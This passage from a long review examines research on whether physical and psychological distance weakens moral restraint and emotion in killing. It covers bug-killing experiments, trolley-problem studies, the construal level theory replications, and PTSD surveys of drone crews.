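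Katz and colleagues also tried to find out why the video link changed people's feelings. They asked the students whether they had focused on the big picture or the details, whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, how vivid and real the task had felt, and how far away they had felt. Only the feeling of distance differed between the groups. Students on the link did not find the task significantly less real, which is slight evidence against Grossman's idea that a screen works by making killing seem unreal. The question about the big picture tested construal level theory, but a single question is a weak test.

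### Why the chain of causes is uncertain

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which breaks an effect into steps, estimates each step and multiplies the estimates. Students on the link scored 0.85 points lower on negative emotion, and across all students, each extra point of negative emotion went with 0.71 fewer insects killed. Multiplying the two gives about 0.6 extra insects killed by way of weaker feelings. This indirect effect was statistically significant, even though the overall difference in killing between the groups was not. By a similar calculation, the feeling of distance accounted for just under a third of the gap in emotion.

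Together, the results suggest that the video link makes the insects feel farther away, so students feel less bad about killing them and kill more. However, the researchers randomized only who used the link, so the experiment did not test whether feeling less bad led students to kill more. The randomization does rule out the possibility that less squeamish students chose to use the link.

Students who felt bad may have stopped early, as the chain requires. But those who killed many may have got used to it or persuaded themselves it was fine. Students who never cared about insects would kill more and feel less bad, without either causing the other. Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, studied how people given a similar task kill more as they go on, so the early killings may well affect what follows.

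The students filled in the questionnaire after they had finished, so their answers can't show whether the feelings or the killing came first. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people might feel bad before, during and after each killing. Researchers could test this better by asking students how they felt before each insect. Better still, they could raise or lower people's feelings in some other way and see whether the killing changed.

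The two studies also found different effects of distance. Its effect was significant only on killing in 2017 and only on negative emotion in 2026. On both measures in both studies, however, the difference was in the expected direction, and when the team combined the data, the two patterns did not differ reliably. Small effects on both measures would produce these results, because each study would then detect one or the other partly by luck. But the same laboratory ran both studies, with students from one university, and the combined analysis was exploratory.

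Katz and colleagues think blunted emotion might also protect people from post-traumatic stress, and they cite the diagnostic manual's rule on electronic media as tacit support. They leave out the rule's exception for exposure at work. The rule also sets out who qualifies for a diagnosis, so it isn't evidence about what people feel.

### Brain signals at two apparent distances

Some researchers have looked for the effect of distance in brain activity, which does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people playing a simple shooting game. A soldier or a civilian appeared in a desert for one second, 400 times. In half of the rounds, the figure stood about two metres away at eye level, and in the other half, players saw it from above and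 from farther off. Fifteen players had to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians. The other 15 saw the same figures and pressed the same button, but were told to spot the man dressed in green. If distance weakens moral conflict, the change of view should have had a greater effect on the people who were shooting.

Alpha waves, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second that weakens when visual attention rises, were weaker in the close view. The N1, an early brain response to the appearance of the figure, was larger in that view. Both differences were significant only among the people told to shoot, and they suggest that these people were more alert at close range.

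But the researchers had designed the study around a different signal, the N2, which peaks about a quarter of a second after the figure appears. Psychologists associate it with a conflict between competing responses. The N2 was larger in the close view, but the increase was not reliably greater for shooting than for spotting, so it did not support the prediction that closeness makes shooting in particular more of a conflict. With 15 people per group, the study could have missed a difference, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 31.

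Behaviour did not change either. Players shot about as fast from above as from close up (552 and 546 milliseconds), and errors stayed below 4 per cent. They had little reason to behave differently, since shooting the soldier was always the correct response and his green clothes made him easy to identify.

The spotting task was also a poor comparison. In interviews afterwards, all the players said they had been shooting, including those told only to spot. The groups still differed in that the shooters heard a gunshot and watched the soldier fall, while the spotters did not. That difference could explain why the shooters were more alert at close range, even if conscience played no part. Petras and colleagues concluded that distance lowers moral engagement, but they measured something closer to attention.

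Schiano Lomoriello, Meconi and colleagues (2018), in *Out of sight out of mind*, showed students photographs of faces with either a needle or a cotton bud against the cheek and asked them which it was. Seventeen students saw faces large enough to seem about two metres away, and another 17 saw smaller faces that seemed three metres away. In the group that saw the larger faces, the brain responded differently to the needle and the cotton bud, which the researchers take as a sign of empathy. The group that saw the smaller faces did not show this difference, although both groups gave the right answer about 98 per cent of the time.

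This is the clearest case here of people noticing a harm without the usual sign of feeling it. But the groups were small, and a difference in scalp voltage does not directly measure concern for another person. If the effect depends on the size of the face on the screen, an operator can undo it by zooming in. The farther of the two distances is roughly ten feet, and according to Sixta Rinehart, a Reaper's camera can seem to bring its crew about that close.

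### Blurring a face

Grossman thought that the victim's distance mattered, and also whether the killer could see the victim's face. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the face by changing it on a screen and keeping everything else the same. They ran three online experiments with about 200 people each. Participants divided two dollars between themselves and a partner however they liked. They played several rounds, each with a different partner, and one round counted for real money.

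In the first experiment, half of the participants saw a clear photograph of each partner, and the other half saw the photograph with the face reduced to a coarse grid of coloured squares. People who saw blurred faces gave about 14 cents less. In the second experiment, every participant saw some faces blurred and others clear, and the difference grew to about 29 cents, perhaps because participants could now compare the two, or because they guessed what the researchers were testing.

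The third experiment is the most relevant to acting through a screen. Before each round, the participant and the partner spent 30 seconds on a live video call, with a filter that either blurred the partner's face or left it clear. Participants gave about 17 cents less to partners whose faces were blurred. Across the three experiments, the researchers estimate that blurring made people about 15 per cent more selfish.

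They also had participants divide money between the partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring the partner's face made no difference in the first experiment, sent more money to the charity in the second, and sent less in the third. If blurring simply made people care less about the partner, the charity should have received more every time. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation for the mixed results.

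Köbis and colleagues interpret the selfishness as moral disengagement. In their view, the blur makes the partner less of an individual, so taking the money causes less guilt. This is a reasonable reading, but they did not measure guilt. The experiments also didn't involve hurting anyone, and a person who keeps an extra 17 cents from a stranger may still refuse to injure one. The experiments do establish that changing the picture can alter what people do when the distance stays the same, which supports Cummings's view that designers share responsibility for how operators behave.

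A screen may have a milder effect of this kind without any blurring. The British Psychological Society describes research on the "Medusa effect", in which people attribute less of a mind to a face in a picture of a picture than to a face in a picture. The research used only still photographs, so it is hard to know whether video has the same effect.

### Insects and avatars in place of people

In several of these experiments, how bad participants felt did not match how much they held back. Milgram's teachers trembled but kept giving shocks, and the students in the 2026 study felt less bad over the video link but did not clearly kill more. Inferring one from the other is therefore risky.

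Experiments with insects, photographs and a virtual woman suggest that distance weakens feeling, though most of the effects are modest. Almost all the evidence that distance weakens restraint against hurting a human being comes from Milgram, whose participants were under orders. Across the four distances he tested, obedience fell most when the victim was in the same room as the participant, a condition that no screen can reproduce.

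Ladybugs are poor substitutes for people, and it is hard to say whether studies that use them understate or overstate the effect of distance. A ladybug can't plead or look back, so being in the same room with it affects participants less than being in the same room with a person would, which suggests the studies understate the effect. But hardly anyone would kill a person to test a machine, whether in the same room or over a video link, so distance may make little difference when the victim is a person. In that case the studies overstate its effect.

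Psychologists who use the method do not assume that insects always stand in equally well for people either. In bug-killing experiments for his doctoral thesis, Webber (2014) varied how human the insects seemed to test whether denying a victim human qualities makes killing easier. Katz and colleagues warn that their task could feel real to the students without involving the same mental process as killing in war.

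Avatars are better substitutes for real victims in studies of feeling than in studies of restraint. The virtual learner made participants' hearts beat faster even though they knew she did not exist. But a participant who gave her all 20 shocks did not show a lack of restraint, because there was nobody to hurt. The same is true of a player who shoots a soldier in a game because the instructions say to.

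These experiments also leave out most of what the crews say in their own defence. All but one involved strangers, and the contact was brief. Katz and colleagues suggest that an operator who has watched someone's daily routine for a long time may come to see that person differently.

The exception is one of Milgram's least-known versions, which suggests how much familiarity could matter. The learner was a friend or relative of the teacher and was in the next room, as far away as in the version with the voice. Three of the 20 teachers (15 per cent) went to 450 volts, half the rate among teachers who held a stranger's hand on the plate. Grzyb and Dolinski found something similar on a smaller scale. They expected people who had first taught the learner the material to obey less than people who had only tested him on it, and their results partly confirmed this.

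Twenty people is a very small group. A friend will also want an explanation afterwards, whereas a man whom a drone crew has watched for weeks knows nothing about the crew and will never ask them for one. None of these experiments tested whether this one-sided familiarity makes people hold back.

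## Whether distance changes what people judge to be right

Milgram's teachers and the students at the ladybug grinder believed that they were hurting something. Other psychologists only ask people to read about a case and say what would be right. This separates moral judgment from the effects of orders, nerves and physical disgust, and lets researchers change one detail of a story while keeping the rest the same. But people's answers may not predict what they would do in that situation.

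### The duty to help someone far away

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries have the same duty to donate money that would save a child overseas, because distance makes no moral difference. Many readers still feel that they owe less to the child overseas, possibly because that child is farther away.

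But the two cases differ in several other ways. The passer-by sees the child, while the donor reads about one. The child in the pond probably lives in the passer-by's town. The passer-by can be fairly sure of getting the child out, whereas a donation goes through several hands and may achieve nothing. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, list these as factors that usually accompany closeness: more direct information, a shared group, and more power to help.

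Testing distance alone requires a version of the pond case in which only distance varies. Suppose a woman on a trip abroad is watching live video of a pond when a child falls in. Nobody else is watching, and if she pays 200 dollars, a machine beside the pond will certainly lift him out. Half of the readers learn that the pond is behind her hotel, and the other half that it is at the far end of the country. In both versions, she has the same video and the same power to help, and the child is a foreigner to her. If the second group thinks she owes the child less, distance must be the reason.

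In five experiments, Nagel and Waldmann found that distance alone did not influence people's judgments about the duty to help. A non-significant result can't by itself show that an effect is absent, so they also used Bayesian statistics to compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". This analysis also supported their conclusion.

In the rebuilt case, a camera and a machine give the woman the same direct information and power to help as someone nearby, so any help she gave would be mediated action. The result suggests that people would not excuse her for ignoring the child just because she is far away. But the result concerns only the duty to help, and people may apply different standards to doing harm.

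### Pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor

Most experiments on judgments of harm use the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of the push, although each action kills one man and saves five.

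This does not show an effect of distance, because the two cases also differ in intent, as the review *Beyond Trolleyology* points out. The man on the bridge dies as a means of stopping the trolley, while the man on the side track dies as a side effect. The bystander on the bridge is also close to his victim, touches him and uses his own strength. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) separated these last three features with four versions of the footbridge case. In each, a bystander called Joe can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack.

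| How Joe gets the man off the bridge | Near him | Touches him | Uses his own strength on him | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the man | Yes | No | No | 160 |
| Opens the trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 82 |

Each reader saw one version and rated how acceptable it would be for Joe to act, on a nine-point scale. Ratings did not differ significantly between the nearby and remote switches, or between the hands and the pole. But readers rated using the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations (*d*). Greene and colleagues attributed this difference to what they called personal force, which an agent applies when the force that directly hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Shoving someone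 with a pole involves personal force, but shooting them does not, because an explosion drives the bullet. Pulling a lever that drops a weight on someone does not either, because gravity moves the weight.

The result for the remote switch is less conclusive than the one for the pole. By a rough calculation, a comparison of groups of 82 and 160 people would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in three. So a large effect of distance is unlikely, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small one.

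A second story produced the same pattern. In it, a speedboat has to shed weight to save five drowning swimmers, and one passenger cannot swim. On a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"), readers gave an average of 2.28 to pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he fell off the back.

Greene and colleagues then found that personal force made an act seem worse only when the harm was intended. In one story, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and he knocks a man off on the way. Readers judged this no more harshly than stories in which he killed someone by diverting the trolley. When Joe pushed the man out of his way on purpose, readers judged him more harshly, although the man fell to his death in both versions.

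### The replication in 45 countries

Greene and colleagues recruited most of their participants in public places in New York and Boston. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded 80.6 per cent of the participants from the main analysis, most often for already knowing about trolley problems, as more than half did. Others were confused by the story or failed an attention check. The researchers grouped the countries into three cultural clusters, and the table shows the effect of personal force in each. Positive numbers mean that readers found the act less acceptable when the agent used his own strength.

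| Cluster | Trolley: readers | Trolley: *d* | Speedboat: readers | Speedboat: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 381 | 0.38 | 327 | 0.59 |
| Southern | 622 | 0.51 | 553 | 0.37 |
| Western | 566 | 0.29 | 546 | 0.27 |

In the trolley story, the effect is between 0.6 and 1.1 points on the nine-point scale. The Western figures are lower than the American originals, which were 0.40 for the trolley and 0.69 for the speedboat, as often happens when a larger study repeats a smaller one. Bago and colleagues excluded four fifths of their sample, which would normally be a concern, but the effect hardly changed when they put back the people who knew the problem.

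The finding that personal force matters mainly for intended harm replicated less evenly. The researchers required a Bayes factor of at least 10, meaning that the data fit an effect at least 10 times better than no effect. The Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster. In the Southern cluster it was 9.4, just below the threshold, but it rose above 10 when participants who knew the problem were included. The Eastern cluster's results were inconclusive with or without them.

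Other studies also found that the pattern holds across cultures. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, however, people in Eastern countries found the sacrifice less acceptable overall than people in Western countries did.

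### A button pressed over a link

By Greene and colleagues' definition, neither firing a missile over a satellite link nor firing a rifle involves personal force, and most killing in war lacked it long before anyone killed through a screen. If personal force is what makes killing by hand look worse, people should judge killing with a bayonet more harshly than killing with a drone, but that would give them no reason to judge a drone operator more leniently than a sniper across the street.

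The original switch case is also a misleading model for a drone strike because the man on the side track dies as a side effect, whereas a crew that fires at someone means to kill him. The trapdoor with the remote switch is a closer match. Readers rated it only about 5 out of 9, and Greene and colleagues suspect that dropping a man onto the tracks struck them as an additional deliberate harm. A neighbour killed because he was standing near the target is more like the man on the side track. Intent can matter even when nobody pushes anyone. When Greene and colleagues reanalysed 19 older dilemmas, intended harm without personal force averaged 3.58 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 for harm as a side effect.

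Remote-controlled arms are harder to classify. Suppose an operator uses one to push a man off a platform. Her hand moves a handle and motors move the arm, so strictly speaking she applies no personal force. But some handles push back when the arm meets resistance, and through one of these she could feel the man struggling. Greene and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the way the brain plans movements, and that part of moral judgment rejects any plan to harm someone directly with one's muscles. An operator who had learned to control the arm like her own hand might trigger that rejection. The researchers also allow that the effect may depend on whether agent and victim can interact dynamically, which a force-feedback handle would make possible and a missile would not. These experiments did not test either idea with such a machine, since their scenarios include only hands, poles,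 oars, switches and boats.

It is also unclear why people accept the switch more readily. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* sets out three possibilities: pushing may strengthen the reluctance to harm, an impersonal method may strengthen the wish to save the most people, or both may happen. A drone crew protecting a patrol could likewise approve the same strike because the man on the screen matters less to them or because the soldiers on the ground matter more.

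### The record of construal level theory

Construal level theory gives a different reason to expect distance to affect judgment. It holds that people think about distant things in terms of principles and purposes, so they may judge them that way too. In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reasoned that this would make people stricter about distant offences, because they would give less weight to the details that excuse them. For example, people might consider a thief's hungry child and late pay cheque when judging a theft tomorrow, but not when judging one next year. Their participants did judge distant offences more harshly, and distant good deeds more favourably. If this carried over to drones, a crew that felt far from its target would condemn a wrongful strike more severely than soldiers at the scene, which is roughly the opposite of what Alston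 feared.

Later attempts to repeat the finding mostly failed. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the reverse effect, in which people led to think concretely made more extreme judgments. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) then ran four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance made judgments more extreme, as Eyal and her colleagues had found. But people led to think concretely again made more extreme judgments than those led to think abstractly, as in Gong and Medin's work. This last result is the most damaging, because abstract thinking is supposed to explain why distance matters.

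Aguilar, Brussino and Fernández-Dols (2013) drew another prediction from the theory in *Psychological distance increases uncompromising consequentialism*. A consequentialist judges an act by its results. If distance makes people focus on the purpose of an act, it should make them more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several, and the researchers reported that it did. Brustman and Horton (2022) reported a similar result in a preprint, *Up Close & Personal*, though they describe the support for the theory as partial. People in their research considered killing one to save many less acceptable when the dilemma was written to feel close.

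The two predictions conflict. The first is that distance makes people hold more firmly to a rule such as "do not kill", and the second is that it makes them more willing to break it. A supporter of the theory can reconcile them by saying that some people see the rule as the central feature of a case and others see the result that way. But unless the theory predicts which one a person will focus on, it can fit almost any outcome.

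Both predictions also assume that distance makes people think more abstractly. An international group of researchers set out to test this and invited other laboratories to join. Their invitation, posted by Keil (2020) as *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, reported signs of possible publication bias in the existing research and a typical sample of only 48 people. A study with 24 people in each of two groups can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. If journals publish mainly positive results, the literature will contain many large effects, whether or not they are real.

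In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, published in April 2026, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations on how abstractly people thought, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55, and its confidence interval included zero. With an effect of 0.55, someone who imagined a faraway event would think more abstractly than someone who imagined a nearby one about 65 per cent of the time. With an effect of 0.04, the figure is 51 per cent, and chance alone would give 50.

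Making an event less likely had almost no effect either (0.03). Social distance made people think less abstractly, by 0.27, but a flaw in the measure seems to explain this. Answers meant to differ in abstraction also differed in how positive they sounded, and the effect disappeared when Calderon and colleagues corrected for that. They call the results a "critical challenge" for the theory.

Supporters of the theory have objected that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the descriptions of near and far events were weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time in a reanalysis of part of the data and in a new study. Such faults would hide a real effect, so the true figures may be somewhat higher, but inattention would have to be very common to reduce 0.55 to 0.04.

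The multi-laboratory study did not measure judgements of right and wrong, so it cannot directly refute Aguilar and colleagues, but it does remove most of the support for their explanation. The remaining evidence is for a possible effect of social distance on how harshly people judge, which two teams have found, and a tentative effect on their willingness to sacrifice one person for several. Neither gives much reason to think that 10,000 kilometres would change a drone crew's moral principles. The theory may still describe a real effect of distance in time, but the crew is watching events as they happen.

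### Victims who seem less than human

Apart from any effect of abstraction, a poor picture may affect judgment by making the person in it seem less human. Bandura included dehumanisation among the eight ways people avoid condemning themselves. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found that it increases violence done to gain something, as when a robber hurts a cashier to get the money, but not violence that the attacker thinks the victim deserves (*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, 2017).

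In one set of surveys, people who credited victims with less ability to think and feel were more likely to support sweatshop labour, animal experiments and drone strikes that kill civilians. But this did not predict support for capital punishment, killing in war or drone strikes that kill terrorists. So even for the same weapon, the link depended on who died and why. The surveys show only a correlation, and people who already support a policy may play down its victims' ability to think and feel.

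The same article describes experiments that address this problem. Participants who read dehumanising descriptions of strangers were more willing to harm them for money than participants who read humanising ones. The descriptions did not affect their willingness to harm strangers as punishment for immoral behaviour. The researchers argue that this is because punishment requires a victim with a mind, who can deserve blame, feel the pain and understand what it is for.

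This complicates the argument that seeing their targets as people protects drone crews from detachment. Weeks of watching a man play with his children may make him fully human to the crew, as Neal Scheuneman described. But if the crew also believes that he plants bombs, Rai and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that seeing him as human will make them think it wrong to kill him. A grainy picture may be most dangerous for the other people in the house, who nobody thinks deserve to die. Seeing them more clearly could matter even when seeing the target more clearly does not. However, the participants in these studies were judging policies and imagined strangers, and none of them had to interpret a camera feed.

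### People who put the victim farther away

Distance may influence what people judge to be right, but it can also result from those judgments. The psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe in a just world, in which everyone mostly gets what they deserve. An innocent victim threatens that belief. People can protect it by deciding that the victim was a bad person, or by treating the victim as part of a different world where such things happen.

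Dawtry, Callan and colleagues tested the second possibility in 12 studies, published in 2026 in *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality*. In the first, 101 people in Britain read short stories about someone who suffered a just or an unjust outcome. They then placed the word "You" on a flat surface, closer to or farther from the person's name, to show how similar their values were. They placed it farther away when the outcome was unjust. Further studies found that this distancing was not simply a by-product of blaming or disliking the victims, and that it depended on the victims being innocent. People who only wanted to avoid unpleasant things would be expected to distance themselves from every victim, whatever the victim deserved.

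Dawtry and colleagues also reversed the procedure by setting the victim's position. People judged the same misfortune as more unjust when it happened to someone shown close to them than to someone shown farther away. This need not contradict Nagel and Waldmann's finding that distance alone made no difference, because they studied whether people are owed help, which is a different judgment from whether a misfortune is unjust. In two other studies in the series, people also thought that a person placed near them on the page was more like them, so closeness was confounded with similarity, the kind of confound that Nagel and Waldmann removed.

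If the same process operates in people who cause harm, a crew could begin a shift feeling close to a family and end it feeling remote, though the picture on the screen had not changed. The motive to feel distant would be strongest after a mistake, since the victims would be innocent and the crew responsible. This is speculation, because most of the participants were bystanders to invented and fairly ordinary misfortunes. In the last study, people recalled real events from their own lives and placed themselves farther from the person they had been when something unfair happened to them. The researchers did not test the effect in field settings, over time or across cultures. Still, a drone operator who says afterwards that the people on the screen never seemed quite real may be describing how she coped with the strike rather than how she saw them before it.

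### What travels with distance

Physical distance has very little influence on what people judge to be right when the other features of a case stay the same. Among the features that usually vary with distance, personal force has the best evidence, which comes from many countries. Its effect is moderate, however, and using a gun removes it as completely as acting through a satellite link does. Intent also matters, but acting remotely does not change it. Judgments can also depend on how similar and how human the victim seems, which depends partly on what the interface shows, at least when people do not regard the harm as deserved.

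Showing that a feature influences moral judgment does not show that it should. Greene and colleagues point out that some philosophers defend the distinction between intended harm and side effects because it seems intuitively right. If that intuition depends partly on whether someone used his muscles, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral principle, it gives the distinction weaker support. People may then be too lenient about the trapdoor or too harsh about the push, and the experiments cannot show which.

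Most people would accept a difference in the power to help as a good reason for a difference in duty. A medic standing over a wounded man has a duty to bandage him, but a drone crew that sees the wound on a screen does not, because it can't reach him. The distance itself makes no difference. If the crew can radio for an ambulance, Nagel and Waldmann's results suggest that people would expect it to do so.

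## What surveys of drone crews found about trauma, guilt and burnout

The readers in those experiments judged invented cases, but drone crews take part in real strikes. Since about 2010, military psychologists have asked crews about their sleep, recurring memories and feelings of being cut off from other people. Both sides of the argument about the "PlayStation mentality" can cite the answers, because high rates of PTSD seem to show that the screen didn't shield crews from what they did, and low rates seem to suggest that it did.

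### Two figures from the US Air Force

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* that 47 of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators they surveyed (4.3 per cent) reported symptoms at the level of PTSD. Wayne Chappelle works at the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine. Commanders emailed Predator and Reaper crews based in the United States a link to an anonymous questionnaire, and about 49 per cent of those in the units answered it. Respondents rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). To count as having PTSD-level symptoms, a person had to give at least a 3 to one symptom of re-experiencing, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal.

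A different scoring rule gives a much lower figure. It adds up the 17 ratings and counts only people who score 50 or more out of 85, which indicates a high risk of PTSD. Seventeen of the 47 scored that high, which is 1.6 per cent of the whole sample. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) used this rule and reported 1.57 per cent for 1,094 crew members. The two papers appear to describe the same survey, because the response rate, the number of high scorers and the number of people aged 18 to 25 are identical. If so, the 4.3 and 1.57 per cent figures come from scoring the same answers in two ways.

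In a 2010 survey of 670 crew members, 5 per cent scored 50 or more, compared with 2 per cent of airmen at the same bases who had no combat role. The Air Force then placed psychologists with top-secret clearances in drone units, and some units made their shifts more predictable. By 2012 the share of crew members with high levels of general distress had fallen from about 20 to 11 per cent. These measures may have helped, but the survey method had also changed. In 2010 the researchers visited each unit and handed out paper questionnaires, whereas in 2012 people answered online. Chappelle and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two years.

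The second well-known figure comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 715 drone personnel, all of whom had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15 per cent, or about 44 people, met the symptom criteria for PTSD.

The difference between 4.3 and 6.15 per cent does not show that PTSD became more common, because the two surveys covered different groups. Suppose 43 of 1,000 crew members reach the threshold on a questionnaire, a rate of 4.3 per cent. If 700 of the 1,000 have seen a traumatic event, and all 43 are among those 700, the rate in the smaller group is 6.1 per cent. Nobody can recalculate the 2014 figure this way, because that survey had no question about what people had witnessed.

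The 2019 survey also used a newer checklist, which follows the *DSM-5* and so requires negative changes in thinking and mood as well. A change of rule can shift the measured rate by more than the gap between the surveys, since two rules gave 1.6 and 4.3 per cent for the same people. Chance could also explain the gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.3 per cent figure runs from 3.3 to 5.7 per cent, and a similar calculation for the 2019 figure gives about 4.6 to 8.2. If the true rates were equal, two samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in twelve.

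### Why medical records give lower figures

PTSD looks far rarer in medical records than in surveys. Otto and Webber compared the records of US Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft from 2003 to 2011. According to *Eye in the sky*, a 2017 review by Wallace and Costello, there were 0.9 new cases of PTSD per 1,000 drone pilots and 0.7 per 1,000 of the others. Of the drone pilots, 8.2 per cent had a mental health outcome of any kind, including counselling for family or relationship problems, compared with 6 per cent of the others. These rates were statistically equivalent once Otto and Webber had adjusted for other differences between the groups.

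This study's PTSD comparison rests on three drone pilots and 20 other pilots with the disorder, although people often cite it to show that drone pilots fare no worse than other pilots. The confidence interval for the drone pilots runs from 0.3 to 2.7 per 1,000, so their true rate could have been less than half that of the other pilots or almost four times as high. Later records also suggest that drone pilots fare no worse in mental health generally. Kieffer and Stahlman examined Air Force records from October 2003 to June 2019 and found that both kinds of pilot had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs.

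A 2023 review, however, found that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of other military aircraft, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The review can't settle whether drone crews are worse off than comparable aircrew, because it was a narrative review, which describes existing studies without pooling their data, and it also drew on books and two anonymised cases.

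The survey's rate of 4.3 per cent, or 43 people in 1,000, is almost 50 times the rate that Otto and Webber found in their records study. Much of the gap exists because the two studies counted different things. The survey counted everyone who had the symptoms in a given month, whether or not they had ever seen a doctor, while the records study counted new diagnoses. The records study also left out sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, who made up about half of the people in the survey.

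Crew members also have reasons not to tell doctors about their symptoms, which partly explains the low counts in the records. Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder when they could do so anonymously. Aircrew may be especially reluctant, because a diagnosis can ground them. In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, former Reaper sensor operator Tanner Yackley says that the usual antidepressants put a crew member on non-flying status, and that some doctors still don't believe someone who never deployed can have trauma.

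The surveys may overstate or understate how common symptoms are. People with symptoms may have been more eager to answer than people without, or more afraid to. Only 27 per cent of crew members in special operations units replied in 2012, compared with 57 per cent in Air Combat Command, so if the special operations units did more of the killing, the survey missed many of the people most involved in it. A quarter of those who answered had earlier deployed to combat in crewed aircraft, and some of their symptoms may date from then.

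Clinical interviews are the standard way to check a questionnaire. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues interviewed Air Force crews for *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* and found no current case of PTSD due to remote warfare, according to a summary by Israeli researchers. They did find raised levels of distress, but the distressed operators did not think remote warfare had contributed much to it. An interview is more accurate than a checklist, but it removes the anonymity that makes people candid.

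### The US Army's drone operators

The largest study, Nelson, Wilson and Kurina's *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022), used Army records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who worked as drone operators at some point. Ninety-three of the operators (3.26 per cent) had a diagnosis of PTSD, compared with 6.87 per cent of the other soldiers. Operators were younger and had higher aptitude scores, both of which are associated with lower risk. After adjusting for such differences, Nelson and colleagues estimated that operators were 34 per cent less likely to receive a diagnosis at any given time.

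In their 2026 review, Xue and colleagues wrongly give the rate in this study as 8.2 per cent. They may have confused it with the 8.2 per cent of Air Force pilots who had any mental health outcome in Otto and Webber's study. The error matters because they argue that PTSD is about as common among drone operators as among some combat troops.

Army operators are also less remote than crews in Nevada. Their aircraft mostly fly lower and over shorter distances, often in support of the operators' own units, so the operators may know the soldiers they see die. More than half of the operators had deployed to a combat zone. The statistical model adjusted for how long ago each soldier had last deployed, but not for what happened during that deployment. An infantryman who spent a year under mortar fire and a drone operator who spent it on a guarded base would count as equally exposed. Operators' lower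 rate could therefore be due to their having come under attack less often.

Nelson and colleagues consider a "video game player" effect a plausible explanation of the 2022 finding, citing Alston's 2010 conjecture. They also mention that the Army may select resilient people for the job, or that operators may hide their symptoms to keep working. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Operators were 35 per cent less likely than other soldiers to take a screening test for PTSD, perhaps because they were healthier or because nobody had noticed they were ill. Among those who took the test, nearly a quarter of operators scored 55 or more out of 85, about the same share as among other soldiers.

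### Dead bystanders and shared responsibility

The 2019 Air Force survey is more useful for what predicted the symptoms than for how common they were. Chappelle and colleagues found that people who reported witnessing more mission events in which enemy forces killed civilian bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. So were people who reported more events in which they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. Both associations held whether or not anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders. People aged 31 to 40 and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were also more likely to meet the criteria.

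The finding about killings by the enemy has little to do with guilt over one's own strike, because the crew did not kill these people, though it may have wished it could stop those who did. Tanner Yackley describes something similar. He says the aftermath of a missile was hard to watch, but the things people on the ground did to each other stayed with him most. A person can therefore be deeply affected by seeing a death on a screen without having caused it.

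Feeling shared responsibility bears more directly on moral engagement, because it means seeing a death as partly one's own doing even though the rest of the crew, a commander and often a team of analysts also contributed. Some crew members evidently felt it despite what Bandura called diffusion of responsibility, but the survey can't show how many others used the division of labour to avoid feeling it.

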